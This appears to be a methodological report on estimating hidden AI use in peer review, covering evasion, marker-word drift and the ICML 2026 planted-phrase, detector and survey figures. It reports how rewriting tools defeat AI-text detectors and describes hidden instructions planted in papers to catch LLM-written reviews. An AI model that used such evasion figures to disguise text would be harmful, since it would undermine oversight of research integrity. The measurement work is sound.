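A university could run the grading study itself. Randomly chosen teachers would mark a few hundred essays, drawn at random from every department, in a supervised session without AI. Those marks would give a current human agreement rate for the comparison with an AI system's marks and reflect any change in how students write. For the remaining essays, teachers would record a provisional mark before seeing any suggestion, in a system that logs the time. Teachers may behave better when they know about the logging, so the university would also need to compare these marks with those from courses outside the study. It would estimate the share of AI-drafted comments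 separately, from the feedback text.

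## Allowing for evasion and changing language

Most of the calculations so far assume that AI users don't disguise their text and that human and AI writing stay the same from year to year. But some users do disguise their text, and both kinds of writing have changed since 2022. Disguise usually makes an estimate too low, while changes in language can make it too high or too low.

### Where evasion enters each method

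| Method | What evasion changes | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected detector count | The detector's sensitivity falls | Too low, unless the analyst measured sensitivity on disguised text |
| Mixture estimator | AI text stops resembling the AI reference sample | Too low |
| Excess words | Fewer AI-edited documents contain a marker word | The floor still holds but drops |
| Planted instructions | Fewer phrases reach the submitted review | The floor still holds but drops |
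| Two detectors or two lists | Both miss the same disguised cases | Too low |
| Survey | AI users deny it or don't reply | Too low |

Disguising AI text lowers a mixture estimate. The earlier marker word appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences. Suppose AI wrote 10% of the sentences and its users disguised 30% of those, so that the word appeared in them at the human rate. The estimate would then be 7%.

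Surveys can underestimate AI use even when everyone who replies is truthful. If 25% of reviewers used AI, and 70% of them reply compared with 90% of the others, AI users make up only 20.6% of the replies. A protected question does not correct for people who don't reply.

### What rewriting tools do to detectors

Companies sell tools, often called humanizers, that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Saha and colleagues ran one of these on reviews that AI had written from a simple prompt and on human-written reviews that AI had polished. The table gives the share of each that the detectors labelled "AI".

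| Detector | Full AI drafts, before | Full AI drafts, after | AI-polished, before | AI-polished, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 100% | 44.6% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 65.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| LogLikelihood | 96.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars | 51.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pangram labelled another 48.2% of the disguised drafts "Mixed", so it still flagged AI involvement in 92.8% of them. An organiser who counts both labels misses few of these drafts, but also counts many reviews that people wrote and AI only polished.

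GPTZero seems to cope better, but the last column shows that it often misclassifies reviews that were polished with AI and then disguised. A cautious reviewer might polish a draft with AI, which the rules allow, and then disguise it for fear of a false accusation. If 10% of all reviews were like this, they would add 6.6 percentage points to GPTZero's estimate of the share of AI reviews, compared with 0.3 points without the disguise. Evasion can therefore also make an estimate too high.

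The size of the effect varies widely from test to test. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite or replace 642 published abstracts, then tested the results with GPTZero and version 11 of the same commercial tool, Pangram. Before the AI versions were disguised, Pangram missed between 13% and 20% of them and GPTZero missed between 38% and 45%. Afterwards, both missed at least 96%. The two tests used different kinds of text and different versions of Pangram, and Karr and colleagues counted any score of at least 0.5 as a flag instead of using Pangram's labels, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

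Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, used a public comparison from October 2026 of 11 commercial rewriting tools. Seven commercial detectors scored each rewritten text for the probability that a person wrote it. The average score ranged from 0.13 for the least effective tool to 0.96 for the most effective. The least effective tool had defeated both detectors in the test by Karr and colleagues.

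Detection results also go out of date. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram held up well against rewriting tools, while the other detectors' results varied by case. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting did not make AI text harder to detect, but heavy rewriting cut the catch rate of the most susceptible detector from 99.5% to 67.5%. This evidence does not support using a single sensitivity figure for disguised text.

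### Correcting for disguised text

Emi's detector labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. Suppose that 30% of the reviewers' AI texts went through a rewriting tool, and that the detector catches 100% of undisguised AI reviews and 44.6% of disguised ones, as Pangram did above. Its average sensitivity is then

0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 44.6% = 83.4%

If there are no false positives, the true share is 0.21 / 0.834, or about 25%. With the 3.4% catch rate that Karr and colleagues measured for Pangram on recent abstracts, it would be about 30%.

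We cannot tell from the detector's count how many users disguised their text, because a true share of 21% with no disguise produces the same flags as a true share of 25% with some disguise. This is a particular problem when estimating trends. If the true share rose from 21% to 29% in a year while the disguised proportion rose from zero to half, the detector would flag 21% in both years.

### Marker words that fall out of use

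A marker word can stop working even if nobody uses a rewriting tool. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked monthly word frequencies in nearly 1.3 million arXiv abstracts. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words began to fall in April 2024, just after two widely read papers named such words as signs of ChatGPT. Less publicised words such as "significant" and "additionally" kept rising.

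Geng and Trotta think authors started avoiding the publicised words. Other researchers had attributed the fall in these words' use to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta argue that a new model would have caused a later fall. Both causes have probably contributed since then. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that the preference for "delve" was much weaker in GPT-5 than in earlier OpenAI models.

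Some of the less conspicuous marker words later declined too. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, counted 31 marker words in the abstracts of engineering journals. Their combined frequency peaked at 58.4 per 10,000 words in June 2025 and fell to 51.5 by December, against about 27 expected from the pre-ChatGPT trend. Between the first and second halves of 2025, "additionally" fell by 28% and "crucial" by 21%, although both had still been rising in Geng and Trotta's data. Over the same period, "robust" rose by 32% and "paradigm" by 78%.

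The surplus fell by more than a fifth in six months, but a matching fall in AI use is implausible. Cokyasar cites a Wiley survey in which 84% of researchers reported using AI tools in their work in August 2025, up from 57% a year earlier. Emphatic words such as "clearly" also kept becoming more common in the same abstracts while words on the marker list became less common.

Word use changed in a similar way in the journals of MDPI, an open-access publisher. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that the share of their abstracts containing "crucial" fell from 9.9% in 2024 to 7.9% in 2025, while the share containing "enhance" rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) concludes that a word list validated for one year soon becomes outdated.

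### People who write more like AI

People may also pick up AI phrasing and use it in their own writing. Yakura and colleagues looked for this in unscripted podcast conversations, where speakers cannot paste in a chatbot's words. They compared each word's frequency with a forecast based on other words whose frequencies had followed a similar path before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, the frequency of "delve" was about 44% above its forecast 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, but later fell below the forecast. For the 1% of words that ChatGPT favoured most, the median peak was about 50% above the forecast.

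In the same paper, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, players describing new pictures used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. This is good evidence that exposure can change people's vocabulary, at least for a few minutes.

In the earlier marker-word example, a 20% rise in human use of the word raised the estimate from 10% to 14.5%, so a 50% rise would badly distort any estimate based on one word.

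Human imitation can't explain the largest changes in published writing, however. "Underscore" appeared 24 times as often as expected in Cokyasar's engineering abstracts, but it became less common in the podcasts after ChatGPT's release. The risk of mistaking imitation for AI use is greater with common words. Authors are less likely to notice and avoid them, but a small change in how often people use them can produce a large surplus.

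Detectors trained on old human text have a related problem, because human writing changes over time. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) simulated this by training detectors on human text from 2010 or earlier and testing them on text from 2010 to 2020. The detectors wrongly labelled some of the newer human text as AI text, which shifted the estimated AI share even though the researchers knew which text people had written.

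| Change over time | Usual bias in the trend line |
|---|---|
| More users disguise their text | Downwards |
| Authors avoid publicised marker words | Downwards |
| Newer models use the old marker words less | Downwards |
| Newer models use some listed words more | Upwards |
| People pick up AI phrasing | Upwards |
| Human style moves away from a detector's old training text | Upwards |

These biases could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to. A flat trend from a fixed method is therefore weak evidence that AI use has stopped growing.

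### Why punishment spoils the measurement

If organisers punish people based on an indicator, AI users have a reason to avoid triggering it. Suppose AI use stays at 25% of reviews, but the disguised share of that use rises from 10% to 50% after a conference announces penalties. Using the catch rates above, the share of reviews that Pangram flags falls from 23.6% to 18.1%. The organisers may well conclude that the penalties cut AI use by almost a quarter, even though it did not change.

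Penalties can also deter people, so a fall in flags might partly or wholly reflect a real drop in AI use. The position paper track of NeurIPS 2026, for papers that argue a viewpoint, rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) for substantial AI use. The organisers relied partly on the proportion of each paper's passages that Pangram had flagged, as Saha and colleagues report. If the same check finds 10% next year, that figure alone won't show how many authors stopped using AI and how many hid it better.

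People who follow the rules also have an incentive to hide their AI use. To simulate permitted editing, Karr and colleagues asked an LLM to improve the prose of abstracts without giving it the articles. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while both detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the disguised AI versions. The edits went beyond correcting grammar, and Pangram flagged far fewer of the carefully polished reviews in the collection by Saha and colleagues. Even so, an honest author who reads these figures could reasonably decide that disguise is safer.

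ICML created the same tension when it used planted phrases to catch reviewers and rejected their papers. A conference may still decide that enforcement matters more than a clean time series, but it should not expect one indicator to serve both purposes for long.

### Unpublished lists and fresh reference samples

Organisers can keep their marker list private until they have collected the reviews. They can publish a digital fingerprint of the list in advance so that outsiders can later check that it wasn't changed. Geng and Trotta's results support secrecy, since use of the publicised words fell first. Cokyasar chose 40 words using only abstracts published before April 2024, and in later months they averaged 156% above their projected frequency. But secrecy doesn't help when a new model changes its vocabulary, and a conference can use a list only once before publishing it.

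Updating the list of marker words helps account for new models. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used a new set of marker words for each year and estimated that AI had influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. A list chosen this way needs the split-sample check that Lee used on Korean abstracts. Analysts should also run the old and new lists on the same year to show how much of any rise comes from changing the list.

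A mixture estimator or a detector needs the same maintenance. The analyst should generate AI samples with current models and pass some of them through current rewriting tools to measure how much sensitivity falls. Recent human text is harder to get because an analyst can no longer assume that an ordinary document is free of AI, but supervised writing sessions would supply some. *Hitting a Moving Target* also found that detectors which adapt to the texts under study handled changes in human style better than detectors with fixed training.

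### Words that AI avoids

Some words have become less common since ChatGPT's release, including "is" and "are" in arXiv abstracts. Bekkerman and colleagues found the same decline in plain words such as "good", "show" and "happen". Gray suggests in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that these words are useful markers because it is easier to remove a conspicuous word than to add missing ones naturally.

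The excess-word formula also works for a deficit. An LLM cannot put a word in fewer than 0% of its documents, so if h is again the share expected to contain the word without AI and q the share that do, the smallest hidden share that fits is

π ≥ 1 − q/h

"Thus" appeared in 4.6% of MDPI abstracts in 2022 and 2.6% in 2025. If the rate would have stayed at 4.6% without AI, the floor on the AI share is 43%. If it would have continued its slight decline to 4.0%, the floor is 35%. Both figures assume that AI users would otherwise have written "thus" as often as everybody else, and both come from a word whose fall was already known, so they are probably too high. An analyst would need many such words, chosen in advance, and a placebo test on earlier years.

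### Audits kept apart from discipline

A conference could give a separate team a random sample of its reviews, with names removed, and promise to use the results only for statistics. The promise helps only if reviewers believe it, and it does little if another team screens the same reviews to punish violations, because reviewers will disguise their text anyway. An audit works best before a conference starts enforcing a rule on AI use, or in a group exempted from penalties.

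The audit could also use a protected question to ask each reviewer whether they used AI on one of their reviews, chosen at random, and then disguised the result. Suppose 1,000 reviewers answer in Warner's design at the 70% setting, and the survey estimate is that 7.5% of all reviews were disguised in this way. Each disguised review has a 55.4% chance of not being labeled "AI" by Pangram, so the correction is 0.075 × 0.554, or 4.2 percentage points. Adding this to the 21% gives 25.2%, with a standard error of about two points from the survey. This estimate depends on reviewers admitting to disguise, which may be harder to admit than AI use itself.

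### Reporting a range

Without such a survey, it is best to report the estimate under several evasion rates. The table starts from the same 21% flagged share and assumes no false positives and a 100% catch rate on undisguised text. The columns use the catch rates that GPTZero and Pangram achieved on disguised text in the tests above.

| AI reviews that users disguised | Detector catches 86.7% of them | Detector catches 44.6% of them | Detector catches 3.4% of them |
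|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 21.3% | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| 30% | 21.9% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 40.6% |

Analysts should publish the whole table and explain why they consider some rows more plausible than others. The true share could be higher than the top of the range, because more than half of users could be disguising their text. It could also be lower than the bottom unless the false positive rate is close to zero, including for people who polished their own reviews and then disguised them. When estimating a trend, analysts should also let the evasion rate differ between years, and report a rise only if it appears under every combination of assumptions that seems plausible.

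## Reconciling estimates that disagree

Organisers who measure hidden AI use with several methods usually get different estimates. At ICML 2026, planted phrases, a commercial detector and an anonymous survey were used on the same pool of reviewers. Among those who had agreed not to use LLMs, the results were 1.5%, 48% and 22.5% respectively. Most of the disagreement has identifiable causes, and the experiment that ran alongside the measurements helps show which figures are more reliable.

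### Three instruments and one pool of reviewers

ICML assigned each main-track reviewer one policy for all their papers, either a ban on LLMs (Policy A) or limited use (Policy B). Of the 16,824 reviewers ICML asked beforehand, 2,726 preferred Policy A, 5,711 preferred Policy B and 8,387 would accept either. Another 486 joined during the reviewing period and had to follow Policy A.

Dudík and his co-authors built two random draws into this process. The first moved 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B to Policy A, so that only Policy A reviewers would read them. The second assigned reviewers who would accept either policy and whose papers all allowed Policy B, putting 1,008 under Policy A and 912 under Policy B.

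The researchers then ran Pangram on two samples of reviews. For the first, they took 100 reviews from each of eight combinations of paper policy and reviewer policy, and weighted the results to represent all 90,822 main-track reviews. For the second, they took 500 reviews from each of the two randomised groups of reviewers. A review counted as human-written only if Pangram labelled it "Human", so "Mixed" reviews were counted as AI.

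The survey ran from 5 to 19 July 2026, more than two months after ICML announced its decisions. It drew 1,486 replies, 1,311 of them from reviewers. Of those reviewers, 732 said they had worked under Policy A and 425 under Policy B. ICML did not invite reviewers it had already caught breaking the rules.

| Instrument | What it counts | Policy A (ban) | Policy B (limited use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted phrases | Reviews that contain both phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
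| Survey | Responding reviewers who reported any LLM use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Pangram, by the paper's policy | Reviews not labelled "Human" | 48% | 63% |
| Pangram, by the reviewer's policy | Reviews not labelled "Human" | about 50% | about 70% |
| Pangram, randomised reviewers only | Reviews not labelled "Human" | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The fourth row roughly regroups the published results by each reviewer's own policy, to allow a fair comparison with the survey, which sorts people the same way. A paper that allowed Policy B could have reviewers under either policy, so the 63% includes many reviews by people who had agreed not to use LLMs. Pangram labelled 29.0% of reviews "Human" among reviewers who chose Policy B and 37.0% among those assigned to it by the draw. Weighting these by the number of reviewers gives about 30%, which leaves about 70% with some sign of AI. The same calculation for Policy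 A uses 59.0% for reviewers who chose it and 47.4% for those who would have accepted either.

### Why the survey figure changes sides

Under the ban, the survey figure is less than half the detector's. Under Policy B, it is more than 20 points higher.

The estimates differ partly because some count reviews and others count reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues caught 506 reviewers with planted phrases, about 4.7% of the roughly 10,700 main-track reviewers under Policy A. That is three times the share of reviews they caught, 1.5%. Converting the detector's figure from reviews to reviewers can't lower it if everybody writes about five reviews, so if AI contributed to half of the Policy A reviews, at least half of the Policy A reviewers used it. Counting reviewers throughout therefore brings the planted-phrase estimate closer to the survey's and leaves the survey's at least as far below the detector's.

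Under Policy B, reviewers had little reason to hide their LLM use, and the survey could record uses that a detector would miss. Using an LLM to understand a paper doesn't show up in the review's text, and Saha and colleagues found that Pangram misses about three-quarters of carefully polished reviews. A reviewer who used an LLM for one of five reviews counts as one user in the survey, but adds at most one review out of five to the detector's count.

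All of this also applies under Policy A, but reviewers there had a strong reason not to disclose LLM use. The review form, which Dudík et al. reproduce, required every reviewer to affirm full compliance with the assigned policy, so a reviewer who admitted LLM use in July was also admitting to a false declaration.

Only about 7% of reviewers replied to the survey. If half of the Policy A reviewers used AI and they replied as often as everybody else, 55% of the users who replied must have denied using it. If instead nobody lied, users must have replied at 29% of the rate of non-users, for example about 3% against 11%. Both probably happened, and the survey can't show how much each contributed.

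Smaller adjustments don't close the gap:

- Adding the caught violators back raises the 22.5% to between 24% and 26%, depending on how many the survey excluded.
- Reviewers with ICML's top award made up 41% of the respondents but 25% of all reviewers. Reweighting for awards gives 23.3%.
- Another 154 reviewers were unsure of their policy or skipped the question. Subtracting the published counts shows that 108 of them, or 70%, had used an LLM. Even if all 108 had worked under the ban, the figure would rise only to 32.5%.

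The last group is revealing all the same, since some of them may have preferred not to say that a ban applied to them.

ICML had an earlier warning that self-reports might be too low. In November 2025 it asked past reviewers how they would behave if they preferred the permissive policy but had to follow the ban. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", and cautioned that people may describe themselves as more moral than they are. ICML later assigned nobody who preferred the permissive policy (Policy B) to the ban (Policy A), which should have made compliance better than the answers implied.

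### Could the detector be wrong instead?

The survey and the detector would also agree if Pangram wrongly flagged many human reviews. If the true share were 22.5%, Pangram would need a false positive rate of about 35% to produce an apparent share of 50%, even if it missed nothing.

The ICML data alone can't rule that out. The reviewers with the fewest flags were those who had asked for the ban, and Pangram marked 41% of their reviews, so the sample is compatible with any false positive rate up to 41%. The main evidence against a high false positive rate is that Saha and colleagues found no flags on old human reviews. But they tested version 3.0, and people in 2026 may write differently or use the grammar checkers that the ban exempted, some of which now contain an LLM. If every reviewer who obeyed the ban had accepted all of Grammarly's suggestions, the false positive rate would be 11%, as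 in the Grammarly test described earlier. The corrected share would then be 43%, still nearly twice the survey's figure. Running the current detector on ICML reviews from 2022 or earlier would be a better check.

A second mismatch, over how reviewers used AI rather than whether they did, is harder to explain. Pangram flagged about 70% of Policy B reviews, but it flags only about a quarter of carefully polished ones. Even if 91.5% of reviews had some AI help, at least 64% would have to involve more than careful polishing to account for the flags. Yet only 22.8% of Policy B reviewers said they had an LLM expand their notes into full text, and 16.2% said it drafted an outline or part of a review. Reviewers may have under-reported the forbidden kinds of help, or they may have polished carelessly, so that the LLM rewrote far more than they realised.

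The survey's two violation rates need the same caution. Under Policy B, which allowed some AI use, 36.5% of reviewers admitted at least one forbidden use, compared with 22.5% under Policy A, which banned AI use entirely. This is weak evidence that reviewers broke the looser rule more often, because admitting to slightly exceeding a limit is easier than admitting to breaking a total ban. The detector can't check the Policy B rate because it can't distinguish permitted use from forbidden use.

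### What the random draw adds

Pangram labelled 59.0% of reviews "Human" among reviewers who chose a ban on AI and 29.0% among those who chose permission. That 30-point gap combines the effect of the rule with the habits of the people who picked it. Random assignment removes the difference in habits. Among reviewers who were assigned a rule at random, the rates were 48.2% and 35.4%, a gap of 12.8 points with a 95% interval from about 7 to 19.

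Suppose the detector has the same sensitivity, Se, and the same false positive rate, f, in both groups. Then

difference in flagged shares = (Se − f) × (difference in true shares)

Since Se − f can't exceed 100%, the ban lowered AI use by at least 13 points in this sample, before allowing for chance. If Se − f were 80%, the reduction would be 16 points. The 13-point minimum doesn't depend on knowing either error rate, so it is more robust than an estimate that does.

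If f is also close to zero, the ratio of the flagged shares roughly equals the ratio of the true ones, whatever the sensitivity. That ratio is 51.8 / 64.6, or 80%, so the ban removed about a fifth of AI-assisted reviews. The survey, comparing 22.5% with 91.5%, would suggest that it removed three-quarters of the users, and the planted phrases would suggest about half. Neither method covered the same people in both groups, and both depend on behaviour that the ban changes, such as honesty for the survey and pasting unedited output for the planted phrases.

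The detector has this problem too, because reviewers under a ban have more reason to disguise their text. If Pangram caught AI reviews only 80% as often under the ban as under permission, the observed gap in flags could appear with no difference in use. But Policy B may also have encouraged light polishing, which Pangram mostly misses, in which case the true reduction would be larger than 13 points. Two results that don't depend on the detector suggest that the rule did change behaviour. Reviewers randomly assigned to Policy B wrote 199 more characters per review on the same papers, and 61.7% of the non-users who explained themselves in the survey mentioned the policy.

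The random draw of papers gives a larger gap, about 22 points. Pangram labelled 58.8% of reviews "Human" for papers that the draw moved to Policy A and 37.0% for those that stayed under Policy B. But the draw did not randomise reviewers, and the papers that moved also gained reviewers who had asked for the ban, so part of the gap reflects differences in reviewers' habits.

Scores under the two policies were nearly identical, differing by 0.002 on a six-point scale (interval −0.067 to 0.071), but only about 13 reviews in 100 changed from AI-marked to human. If the policy affected scores only through those reviews, dividing the interval by 0.128 gives an effect of about −0.5 to +0.55 points on each. The experiment therefore shows that the choice between these two policies hardly matters for scores, but leaves open how much AI assistance does.

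### From several figures to one statement

The ICML case suggests a procedure for any institution with conflicting estimates.

1. Choose one unit and one kind of use, and convert every figure to it, with a range where the conversion is uncertain.
2. Correct each figure for the errors that somebody has measured.
3. Write down the assumption that each corrected figure rests on, and the direction of the error if it fails.
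4. Combine the figures in one model only if the remaining errors could plausibly fall on either side of the truth.
5. Otherwise, report the range and say which assumption produces each end.

For the share of Policy A reviews in which the reviewer used an LLM, the first three steps give the following.

| Instrument | Figure on this unit | Main assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
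| Planted phrases | At least 1.5% | No human reviewer obeyed the hidden instruction | Slightly too high |
| Survey | 4.5% to 22.5% | Users replied and told the truth as often as others | Too low |
| Pangram, no false positives | At least 50% | Human reviews in 2026 still look human to the detector | Too high |
| Pangram, 11% false positives | At least 43% | Grammar tools cause the only false positives | Too high |

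The low end of the survey range is for users who had AI help on one review in five, and the high end is for users who had it on all of them. Pangram's figures are minimums because they don't include AI help that it missed. If these figures are right, the planted phrases caught only about one in 30 of the AI-assisted reviews.

*Triangulating Truth and Reaching Consensus on Population Size, Prevalence, and More* (Fellows, Corcoran and McIntyre, 2024) offers a careful way to average estimates in public health, where several methods often give incompatible counts of the same hidden group. The model weights each estimate by its precision. An expert can also give each estimate a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the model divides the estimate's standard error by that score. A further term allows the estimates to differ by more than their stated errors, and a diagnostic measures how much of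 the disagreement remains unexplained.

Such a model is unsuitable for the ICML figures. Simple precision weighting of 1.5%, 22.5% and 48% gives 1.5%, because that figure comes from planted phrases covering 53,000 reviews and has a tiny sampling error. Cutting the confidence in it to 0.1 raises the answer only to 4.8%. If the model instead lets the estimates differ widely, the answer moves towards their plain average, 24%. None of these is a sensible estimate. A low confidence score widens an estimate's error equally in both directions, but planted phrases can miss almost any number of users and hardly ever flag a non-user, so the 1.5% should be used as a lower bound.

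Modeling each instrument separately doesn't fix the calculation, because three observed percentages can't determine all the unknowns: the hidden share, the phrase test's sensitivity, the detector's two error rates, the rates at which users replied and told the truth, and the number of reviews per user.

Averaging makes sense for estimates whose remaining errors are independent and have no known direction. Suppose two mixture estimators with separate reference samples give 24% and 27%, with standard errors of two and three points. The weighted average is about 25%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. If both used AI reviews from the same model and prompt, they could share a mistake, and the second estimate would add much less information than that standard error implies.

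The best-supported estimate for ICML is that reviewers used an LLM on at least 43% to 50% of reviews under Policy A, which banned it, provided that Pangram rarely flags unaided reviews from 2026. For Policy B, the same two corrections give at least 66% to 70%, and the survey suggests up to about 92% if the people who replied were typical. The organisers can prove misconduct for only 1.5% of Policy A reviews, and they should publish that figure separately because it measures provable misconduct rather than all LLM use.

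### A reporting checklist

Health statisticians have long published figures that mix counting with modelling. AbouZahr, Boerma and Hogan (2017), in *Global estimates of country health indicators*, distinguish between calculating a figure directly, adjusting it for bias and predicting missing values. They complain that tables often present all three kinds of result the same way, so readers can't tell how much of a figure comes from data. They also found that officials hesitate to accept estimates that their own technical staff cannot explain.

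In 2016 a working group convened by the World Health Organization published GATHER, an 18-item checklist for reporting such estimates. *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)* warns that meeting it is no sign of a good estimate. It means only that readers have the information they need to judge one. A shorter list for hidden AI use could require the following:

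1. The quantity in one sentence, with its unit, population, period and kind of use.
2. The raw count and its denominator, including how many people or texts the study approached, lost and excluded.
3. The detector's version, or the models and prompts behind the AI reference text.
4. Each error rate, with the texts it came from and their date.
5. The result of the same method on old human text, or on a survey question whose true answer is "no".
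6. Every step from the raw count to the final figure, with a mark against each number that is an assumption.
7. Whether the figure is a floor, an estimate or a ceiling.
8. A sampling interval that covers the reference data, and a separate range for the assumptions.
9. Results from every instrument that the study tried, on one unit, including those that disagreed.
10. What people knew about the measurement at the time, and what penalties they faced.

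The ICML paper does well on most of these, but its figures are easy to misread. It groups the headline detector rates by the policy of the paper under review and the survey rates by the reviewer's policy.

### Matching the instrument to the situation

*Summarizing methods for estimating population size for key populations*, a review of HIV research, lists ten ways to count hidden groups, with the assumptions, strengths and weaknesses of each. The table below is organized by situation instead, because an institution usually can't choose what records it has.

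| Situation | Instrument | Check to run with it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many texts, and old human texts from the same source | Mixture estimator, or a corrected detector count | Known mixtures, made with current models and rewriting tools | An estimate |
| Several years of documents, but no idea which models people used | Excess words | The same projection for years before ChatGPT | A floor |
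| A detector with a known false positive rate and unknown sensitivity | Corrected count with sensitivity set to 100% | A defensible minimum sensitivity | A floor, and a ceiling if the minimum holds |
| The institution supplies the file and needs proof in single cases | Random planted phrases | Tests on current models during the review period | Cases, and a floor |
| AI use is allowed but may leave no trace | Direct anonymous survey | Comparison of respondents with everybody invited | An estimate, if enough people reply |
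| AI use breaks a rule and may leave no trace | Protected question, with at least 1,000 people | A question whose true answer is "no" | An estimate, with a wide interval |
| Decisions leave only a score or a status | Compulsory audit of logs and settings | A protected question about tools outside the logs | An estimate |
| The institution wants to know what a rule changed | Random assignment, with one detector for both groups | A test of whether people disguise text more under the rule | A minimum effect, if error rates are equal |
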